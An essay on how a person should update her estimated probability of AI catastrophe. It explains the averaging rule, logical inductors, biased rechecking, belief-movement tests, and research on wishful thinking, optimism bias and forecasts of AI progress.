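Her list of possible results may also be incomplete. An afternoon of thinking could turn up an argument she hadn't considered and move her estimate to 5% or to 80%. She can't describe that argument in advance, but she can assign some probability to a surprise. Unless she has a reason to think the surprise would lower her estimate, she can't expect it to bring relief.

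The recheck is still worth her afternoon, even though she has already adopted the average of its possible results. By the measure used earlier for the safety test, the probability she expects to have given the truth rises from about 60% now to about 64% after the recheck. If she is deciding something, such as whether to change careers, her choice may well depend on whether the recheck gives 14% or 40%.

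### Reasoners that learn by computing

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a formal account of how someone who learns by thinking could obey a version of the averaging rule. Their algorithm, called a logical inductor, assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language such as that of arithmetic. It revises these probabilities day by day, while a slower process generates proofs.

The algorithm treats its probabilities as prices. If it gives a statement 50% on a certain day, then on that day traders can buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm must set its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited loss. The traders in question are computer programs, and they may use any strategy that they can calculate reasonably fast. (Technically, the calculation for day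 n can take no longer than some fixed power of n.)

Suppose the algorithm prices a new claim about a distant digit of π every day. It starts each claim at 40 cents and always lowers the price to 10 cents within a month, well before anyone can calculate the digit. A trader who notices this can sell a share in each new claim at 40 cents and buy it back a month later at 10, making 30 cents every time. The trader's profits would grow without limit, so an algorithm that meets the requirement can't keep doing this. It must eventually start new claims at about 10 cents, even though it still hasn't calculated the digits.

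The same requirement leads to a theorem called No Expected Net Update:

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n( P_f(n)(φ_n) )

The left side is the probability the algorithm assigns on day n to the nth statement in a list. On the right, f(n) is some later day, and E_n is the algorithm's expectation on day n. The sign ≈ means that the gap between the two sides shrinks toward zero as n grows, so today's probability comes to match the probability the algorithm expects to assign later. This is conservation of expected evidence for a reasoner whose new information comes partly from its own computing. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor learns to trust its later probabilities. The planner's case shows that people can't take such trust for granted.

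The result holds only in the long run, which may be extremely long. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The result also concerns endless lists of similar statements, so it doesn't guarantee that a single probability on a single day is any good. And calculation alone can't settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

"Logical Induction" does show that a reasoner can be ignorant of what follows from her evidence without making the same detectable mistake forever. A logical inductor may be badly wrong about a particular digit, but it can't indefinitely mark its prices down in a pattern that a fast enough trading program could spot. The planner says she has spotted such a pattern in herself, since her late-night estimates come down when she reviews them. Like the trading program, she can use the pattern, in her case to correct the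 next late-night estimate before the review. If panic has distorted her judgment in some way she can't detect, she can't use this argument to correct it.

### Wanting a low answer and checking fairly

The planner hopes her recheck will give a low number. That hope can be her reason for rechecking without spoiling the result, but it would spoil the result if it affected which mistakes she could find. She should therefore ask whether the same procedure would have turned up bad news if there had been any.

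A diner checks her restaurant bill only when the total seems too high. One bill in ten is $10 too high, and another one in ten is $10 too low. Each correction she makes is right, but she finds all the overcharges and none of the undercharges, so over a hundred meals she pays $100 less than she owes. If she checked every bill, she could hope for a refund each time and still pay the correct amount in the end.

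The planner could check her p(doom) the way the diner checks her bills. Suppose she started at odds of 1 to 3 and reached 40% through three alarming considerations, each of which doubled her odds, and two reassuring ones, each of which halved them. She now reviews all five and removes any that turn out to be worthless.

| What she strikes out | Her new estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40% |
| One alarming consideration | 25% |
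| Two alarming considerations | 14% |
| All three alarming considerations | 8% |
| One reassuring consideration | 57% |
| Both reassuring considerations | 73% |
| One of each | 40% |

If she examines only the alarming considerations, her estimate can fall to 8% but can't rise above 40%. Even if every consideration she rejects deserves to be rejected, the result will be biased, because she hasn't examined the two considerations that were keeping her estimate down.

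She could examine a single alarming argument fairly, as long as she treats it like the safety test and is ready to raise her estimate if the argument holds up.

A sincere person may still use a procedure that can only lower an estimate. In 2025 a writer on an effective altruism forum divided the question of whether AI would doom humanity by 2040 into eleven claims and arrived at 31%. The writer then multiplied this by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because skilled forecasters had put the risk far lower, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments seemed to think things would be fine. The result was 2.8%, near the middle of the 1% to 5% range the writer had believed beforehand. The writer admitted that this could look like confirmation bias, but promised that they had started with an open mind.

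There is no reason to doubt the promise, but the three factors multiply to 0.09. As a commenter noticed, the method couldn't have given an answer above 9%, whatever the writer had concluded about the eleven claims. Part of the problem was that the writer multiplied the probability by these factors instead of the odds. The correct calculation turns 31% into 3.8%, and would have turned a first result of 90% into 45%. Even with that correction, all three adjustments were for reassuring evidence. Another commenter pointed out that the study behind the 0.2 had deliberately sought out forecasters who were skeptical of AI risk, which the writer might have discovered sooner if they had hoped for a high number.

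Before she begins, the planner should write down the exact claim and its deadline, so that she answers the same question at the end as at the start. She should also decide what finding would raise her estimate and how likely it is. For example, she might give a 40% chance to finding that her odds were inflated fourfold, a 40% chance to finding no error, and a 20% chance to finding that she had been avoiding a frightening argument that ought to double her odds. These findings would put her estimate at 14%, 40% and 57%. Weighted by their chances, they average 33%, so that is her estimate before she starts. If she can't bring herself to give the third possibility any chance, she should ask whether she has evidence against it or merely doesn't want to look.

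Physicists sometimes hide an experiment's result from themselves until they have decided how to analyze the data, so that they can't stop looking for mistakes when they reach a number they like. The planner could similarly decide how much weight to give each consideration, one at a time, and multiply the weights only at the end. She may still be wrong about the weights, but she won't be able to adjust the last one to make the result come out at 15%.

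### Lowering the number by changing the question

An easier way to reach 15% is to change what the number measures. Suppose 15 of the 40 catastrophes in the planner's 100 cases end in extinction, and the other 25 leave people alive but permanently without control of their future. Suppose also that 15 of the 40 happen by 2050, including six of the extinctions.

| What she counts as doom | By 2050 | By 2100 |
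| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction only | 6% | 15% |
| Extinction or permanent loss of control | 15% | 40% |

She can lower the figure from 40% to 15% by counting only extinction or only what happens before 2050, and to 6% by doing both. She still considers each of the 100 cases as likely as she did before. The averaging rule doesn't forbid any of these changes, because the table lists her credences in four different propositions.

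People can make this change without noticing. In the comments on the 2025 post, a forecaster who had taken part in the study put p(doom) at 20% to 30% but extinction below 5%. Another reader had always taken p(doom) to mean extinction and was surprised that other outcomes made up so much of the figure. The study's definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which the world's population stayed below one million or its economy stayed tiny. It therefore left out a future in which an AI seizes power permanently and keeps many millions of people alive.

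A change in values can have the same effect. The post's author was content to live under an AI overlord as long as it treated people well, so he or she didn't count that future as doom. Someone who adopts this view will report a lower p(doom), though she may expect exactly the same things to happen as before. Adding or dropping a condition can also change the number, as with Carlsmith's 5% and 8%, which expressed a single opinion.

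The planner may still learn something from dividing up her 40%. If she lies awake fearing that everyone she loves will be killed, the relevant figure is her 15% for extinction, which was already 15% before she rechecked anything. She can reasonably take some comfort from noticing this. She should still give 40% for the catastrophe she first had in mind, and next month she should compare her new estimate for that catastrophe with the 40%.

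## How people's estimates move in practice

The averaging rule describes someone whose credences are coherent. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to test whether real people follow it using only the sequence of numbers a person gives. A researcher can run the test without knowing what evidence the person had or how much it should have counted, which nobody knows for p(doom).

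### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin define a person's movement as the sum of her squared changes in credence. A fall from 0.40 to 0.15 adds 0.25², or 0.0625. They define her uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is her credence. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. For a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

To see why, let p be her credence today and q her credence tomorrow, which she doesn't know yet. Write E for her expectation. The averaging rule makes E[q] equal to p, so

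expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

In the planner's safety test, movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. The test takes her estimate from 40% to either 25% or 55%, and the movement (the squared change) is 0.0225 in both cases. Her uncertainty (the estimate times one minus the estimate) starts at 0.24 and ends at 0.1875 or 0.2475. Those average 0.2175, so her uncertainty falls by 0.0225 on average.

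If a question is eventually settled, uncertainty ends at zero, so a person should expect total movement equal to her starting uncertainty. Suppose she is about to watch two tosses of a fair coin and puts the chance that both will be heads at 25%. If the first toss is tails, she drops to zero, a movement of 1/16 (the square of the change). If it is heads, she goes to 50% and then to zero or 100%, and the two squared changes add up to 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16, which equals her starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

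The planner at 40% should expect the squared changes in her estimate to total 0.24 by the time she learns the answer. If she falls to 15%, returns to 40%, and does the same again, the squares of those four changes already total 0.25, yet she is as uncertain as when she began.

That doesn't prove she made a mistake, because 0.24 is an average and a coherent person can exceed it. Movement is never negative, so the argument that limits large rises in credence also applies here, and a coherent person has at most a 5% chance of moving at least twenty times the expected total. For someone who starts at 50%, that threshold is a total movement of 5. Augenblick and Rabin lower it to 2.07 with a harder proof, and they suspect from simulations that the true figure is about 1.31. Even a threshold of 1.31 allows about 21 moves of 25 percentage points each.

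### Forecasters, baseball and betting

Averages become informative when they cover many people or many questions. Augenblick and Rabin divided total movement by the total fall in uncertainty in three datasets. For a coherent reasoner, this ratio should be close to 1.

| Whose probabilities | What they were about | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,408 recruited forecasters, 2011–2014 | 291 geopolitical events | 1.20 |
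| FanGraphs, a baseball statistics website | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Bettors on the exchange Betfair | 286,257 sporting contests | 1.05 |

The forecasters' estimates moved 20% more than what they learned justified. Some forecasters also seem to overreact consistently more than others. Among those who gave an above-average number of estimates, excess movement in one half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the other half. The betting market came much closer to the rule, and its ratio of actual to justified movement fell to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades.

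A ratio above 1 can have more than one cause. In simulations, people who gave each new piece of evidence 15% too much weight moved their estimates 16% too much. People who gave their earlier estimate only 5% too little weight moved 14% too much, because they kept partly forgetting what they already knew.

Other people's beliefs show even more excess movement. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a nationally representative survey about wages and found about five times as much movement as the fall in uncertainty justified. People also revised their expectations more when a wage offer was better than they had expected. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting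 and financial markets. Someone who follows AI news every day sees mostly weak evidence, and is likely to overreact to each headline and underreact to the rare report that ought to change her mind.

The movement test would not detect the planner's drift, though. If she goes straight from 40% to 15%, her movement is 0.0625 while her uncertainty falls by 0.1125, so by this measure she has moved too little. If she had planned a fall from 50% to 25%, the two figures would have been equal. The test detects people who move back toward 50% too often. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that a simpler test, which checks whether a group's changes average zero, would be better at detecting a steady drift toward one answer.

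Even the simpler test needs a lot of data. In one simulation, people started at 60% when they should have started at 50%, then weighed their evidence correctly. With 100 separate sequences of beliefs, it detected the wrong starting point about half the time. The planner has only one sequence, and her question may not be settled in her lifetime.

### Two moods and two numbers

Some people who work on AI risk report that their estimates swing without any news to explain the change. One day they can't see how things could turn out well, and on another the whole argument seems far-fetched.

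A commenter on an internet forum calculated how surprising such swings should be to someone whose estimate moves between 20% and 30%. When her estimate is 20%, she can give it at most a 20/30, or two-thirds, chance of reaching 30%. When it is 30%, she can give it at most a 70/80, or seven-eighths, chance of returning to 20%. The chance of one round trip is therefore at most 7/12, and the chance of ten in a row is at most (7/12)¹⁰, just under half a percent. People who expect to swing between the same two estimates several times a week all year are predicting something that a coherent person would consider almost impossible.

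Wider swings are harder to justify. The chance that the planner's estimate falls from 40% to 15% and returns to 40% is at most 26%, and the chance that it does this twice is at most 7%.

Some of the swing may come from how people report their estimates. A person with a steady opinion may still give a slightly different number each time someone asks. If her answers scatter around that opinion with a standard deviation of ten points, each new answer adds 0.02 to her movement on average. A dozen new answers would use up the planner's whole 0.24 even if her opinion never changed. Augenblick and Rabin considered this explanation for their forecasters, but calculated that it would require errors of about 13 points for credences near 50%, which they found implausibly large. They also suggest that errors that large might be better treated as a flaw in the person's beliefs than as noise in the data.

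Katja Grace, who devised the example of the boat and the waterfall, has suggested another explanation. Perhaps people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, and different parts come to mind at different times. A person's estimate at three in the morning may then be a fair response to the arguments they can remember at that hour.

Averaging one's estimates across moods can give the wrong answer. Suppose a woman would put the odds of catastrophe at 1 to 3 before considering any evidence. Her alarming evidence multiplies those odds by nine, and her reassuring evidence divides them by some other number. On bad nights she remembers only the alarming evidence, and on good mornings only the reassuring evidence.

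| Reassuring evidence divides the odds by | Bad night | Good morning | Average of the two | All the evidence together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 75% | 4% | 39% | 25% |
| 2 | 75% | 14% | 45% | 60% |

The average is too high in one case and too low in the other. She needs to combine both halves of the evidence, and since she can't do that in her head, she should write them down.

Averaging makes more sense if the planner has the same evidence in both moods and can't tell in which mood she weighs it properly. If she thinks her anxious estimate of 40% and her calm estimate of 15% are equally likely to be right, her credence should be 27.5% in either mood. The weights depend on how likely each estimate is to be right, not on how much time she spends in each mood, so being frightened six days a week is no reason to give the anxious estimate six sevenths of the weight.

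### Seeing what one hopes to see

Moods can push an estimate either way, whereas the planner wants hers to go down. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested whether people who fear an outcome become worse at recognizing signs of it.

In the first experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, participants saw a striped patch for about a seventh of a second and had to say whether it leaned left or right. One direction was a warning that there was a one in three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. The researchers paid participants for accuracy, and the answers had no effect on whether the shock came, so a participant who mistook a warning for a harmless patch could gain only a few calmer seconds. Later experiments used the threat of losing money and other visual tasks.

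| Participants | Task | Threat | How much less accurate people were on threatening patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | Which way a patch leans | Electric shock | 4.1 points |
| 221 | Which way a patch leans | Losing money | 16.5 points |
| 426 | Which way a series of eight patches tends to lean | Losing money | 4.3 points |
| 407 | Whether more of 100 dots are red or blue | Losing money | 8.5 points |

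Across the four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of harmless patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. Ambiguity made the bias worse, and with the shocks it rose from about 2 points for the easiest patches to about 8 for the hardest. Raising the reward for a correct answer, in one case from five pence to ten pounds, did not reduce the bias overall. Higher rewards seemed to help only when people could use extra effort to get better evidence, as some did by counting the dots.

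In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues described the same payments to some participants as losses and to others as gains. Participants facing losses were biased by about 14 points toward the pleasant answer, while those hoping for gains were biased by about 5 points away from it. Fear of a bad outcome therefore seems to distort people's judgment more than hope for a good one.

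The shock experiment also directly tests the averaging rule, because participants reported their confidence. Half the patches were threatening, so participants' credence that they had just seen a threatening one should have averaged 50%. It averaged 48.57%. That gap of 1.43 points is too large to put down to chance, but it is much smaller than the 25-point drop the planner hopes for.

Engelmann and colleagues warn against applying their figures to other settings because the effect's size varied so much between tasks. P(doom) is frightening and extremely ambiguous, which should make the bias worse, but people have far longer to estimate it than the study's seventh of a second, which could make the bias weaker.

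### Eleven years of symptoms

In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey studied the fear of Huntington's disease, which people live with for decades. The disease is a fatal hereditary brain disorder that usually appears in early middle age. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, and everyone who carries it will develop the disease if they live long enough. A blood test costing a few hundred dollars shows with certainty whether someone carries it.

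Oster and colleagues used a study, begun in 1999, of 1,001 at-risk people who hadn't taken the test. Only about 7% took it over the next ten years or so. At regular visits, participants rated their chance of carrying the gene from 0 to 100. A doctor also examined them for signs of the disease but did not tell them the result.

People with few signs of the disease put their risk at about 40% on average, not far below the true figure of about 50%. As the disease advanced and the true risk rose toward 100%, the average estimate rose only to just over 50%. For each ten points of extra risk, people raised their estimates by about one point. Among those whose signs made the examining doctor at least 99% sure they had the disease, 11% said there was no chance they carried the gene.

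People who were unsure whether they had the gene acted on their optimism. They retired at the same rate as people who knew they didn't have it, whereas people who knew they had it were more than twice as likely to retire. Oster and colleagues explain this with Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which the pleasure of anticipating a good future makes up for the drawbacks of optimism.

Huntington's can impair thinking, so some of these people may have been confused. Oster and colleagues reply that people with only mild signs showed the same pattern, and that confusion would not make everyone err in the same direction. The sample also excluded anyone who had already taken the test, though few people at risk ever take it.

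Checking for violations of the averaging rule would not have revealed this mistake, because someone who ignores all evidence keeps the same credence forever, so her expected future credence always equals her present one. Oster and colleagues could detect the underreaction only because doctors know what involuntary movements mean in a person with an affected parent. Experts still disagree about what the comparable signs would be for AI.

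### Good news and bad news

If people accept good news more readily than bad, their estimates of danger will drift down even when the news is balanced. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*. According to Scientific American's *Neural Responses Reveal Our Optimistic Bent*, they asked 19 people aged 19 to 27 to estimate their chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, such as various diseases. After each estimate, participants saw how common the misfortune was among people like them, and later they estimated again. Fifteen of the 19 (79%) revised more when the figure was better than their own estimate than when it was worse.

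In 2016 the psychologist Punit Shah and colleagues objected that perfectly rational people could produce the same result. For example, suppose a woman believes that 30% of people like her will suffer a burglary, but puts her own chance at 20% because she lives on the third floor. She then learns that the true average is 25%. The researchers testing her count this as bad news because 25% is higher than her own 20%. But it is lower than the average she had assumed, so she should lower her own estimate, to about 16% if she keeps the same advantage over the average person. To the researchers, she will then look like someone who refused to accept bad news.

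Garrett and Sharot (*Optimistic update bias holds firm*, 2017) answered that the asymmetry also appears with pleasant events, where good news means a higher number, and that people come closer to Bayes' rule after good news than after bad. Shah and other critics then reported in 2022 that people showed a similar asymmetry for neutral events. If so, a wish for comfort is unlikely to explain the original effect. Garrett and Sharot (*There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, 2023) tried to reproduce that result with 100 new participants and events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. They found no asymmetry, even after leaving out cases like the burglary example.

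Shah also co-authored *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022), which supports the original finding for unpleasant events. In that study, healthy people revised their estimates more after good news than after bad, while people with depression revised by similar amounts after both. The asymmetry is probably real in healthy people, though it is harder to say how much of it is a mistake.

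The tendency to take in good news better than bad may disappear when people are under threat. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (2018), Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues told 19 people that they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic at the end of the session, on camera and before judges. Another 16 people expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge. Both groups then did the task with misfortunes and statistics. The people awaiting the speech took in bad news roughly as well as good news. The same pattern appeared in firefighters on duty, and the more anxious ones took in bad news better.

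This is compatible with the experiments with shocks, in which frightened people avoided the bad answer. Those participants were judging the thing they feared, so a comforting answer brought immediate relief. Garrett and colleagues deliberately chose a threat unrelated to the questions, and believing that burglary is rare doesn't comfort someone who is dreading a speech.

The planner's fear is about the thing she is estimating, so the shock experiments are closer to her case. Neither kind of study supports her suspicion that fear has made her estimate too high. Anxious and depressed people weighed good and bad news more evenly than others did, and people facing a shock erred toward believing they were safe. Panic may still have raised her estimate, but she would need evidence from her own reasoning to show it.

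### What forecasters expected of AI

Few people have recorded how they expect their estimate of AI catastrophe risk to change. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The skeptical group, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records on questions about world events, gave 0.12%. Discussion hardly changed either figure.

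The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best they found was likely to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Each group can expect the other's estimate to move closer to its own, as the planner's optimistic friend could expect the planner's estimate to fall. If years of well-chosen evidence are likely to bring these groups only one point closer, the planner should be surprised if her estimate moves 25 points in an ordinary month.

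The record is fuller for forecasts about AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, would be 32% by the end of the year, but it had reached 94% by September.

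A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction should suspect her method, but this doesn't prove she was irrational. Suppose she answers twenty questions about AI and guesses too low on all of them. If the questions were unrelated, and she was as likely to be too high as too low on each, the chance of this would be about one in a million. But AI test scores and revenue both depend on how fast AI improves. If the pace of progress decided all twenty answers, her twenty errors would count as only one, and she would have had an even chance of guessing too low on every question.

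Many of these forecasts were also of amounts rather than probabilities, and the movement test doesn't apply to amounts such as revenue, which have no ceiling like a credence's 100%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for a quantity without known limits, any series of changing expectations could be very likely for some coherent person. For example, someone who expects revenue to grow unless the market crashes will raise her forecast after nearly every quarter, and the small chance of a crash balances those rises.

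Forecasters often give a median, the value they think the result is equally likely to fall above or below, and the averaging rule doesn't apply to medians. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the best score on a test will be 20% and a 40% chance that it will be 90%. Her median is 20%, although her average is 48%. When the result arrives, her median will either stay at 20% or jump to 90%, so it can't fall, even though she has made no mistake.

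The pattern becomes a fault if she notices it and keeps forecasting the same way. If half of the advances she gave 30% have happened on time, she should now give about 50% to the next one that seems 30% likely to her. She can also overcorrect. Company leaders were the only group in Todd's review that expected slightly too much, so someone who adopted the boldest forecast would have overshot.

None of this shows directly that people have underestimated the chance of catastrophe. In the 2024 study, the concerned group put that chance at 20% and the skeptics put it at 0.12%, yet both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. If a catastrophe would require such AI, and both groups became certain it was coming but learned nothing else, their estimates would rise only to about 22% and 0.13%. Faster progress might raise both further by leaving less time to make AI safe. The superforecasters'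 errors about progress may also be a reason to trust them somewhat less about its consequences, but those errors are a much stronger reason to raise their forecasts of revenue.

The planner can separate the two questions in her own estimate. Suppose her 40% comes from an 80% chance that someone will build an AI capable of overpowering humanity before 2100, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. If rapid progress convinces her that such an AI is certain to be built, her estimate rises to 50%. But if she also learns that these systems are easier to control than she thought, and lowers the second probability from 50% to 35%, her overall estimate falls to 35%, even though AI advanced faster than she expected.
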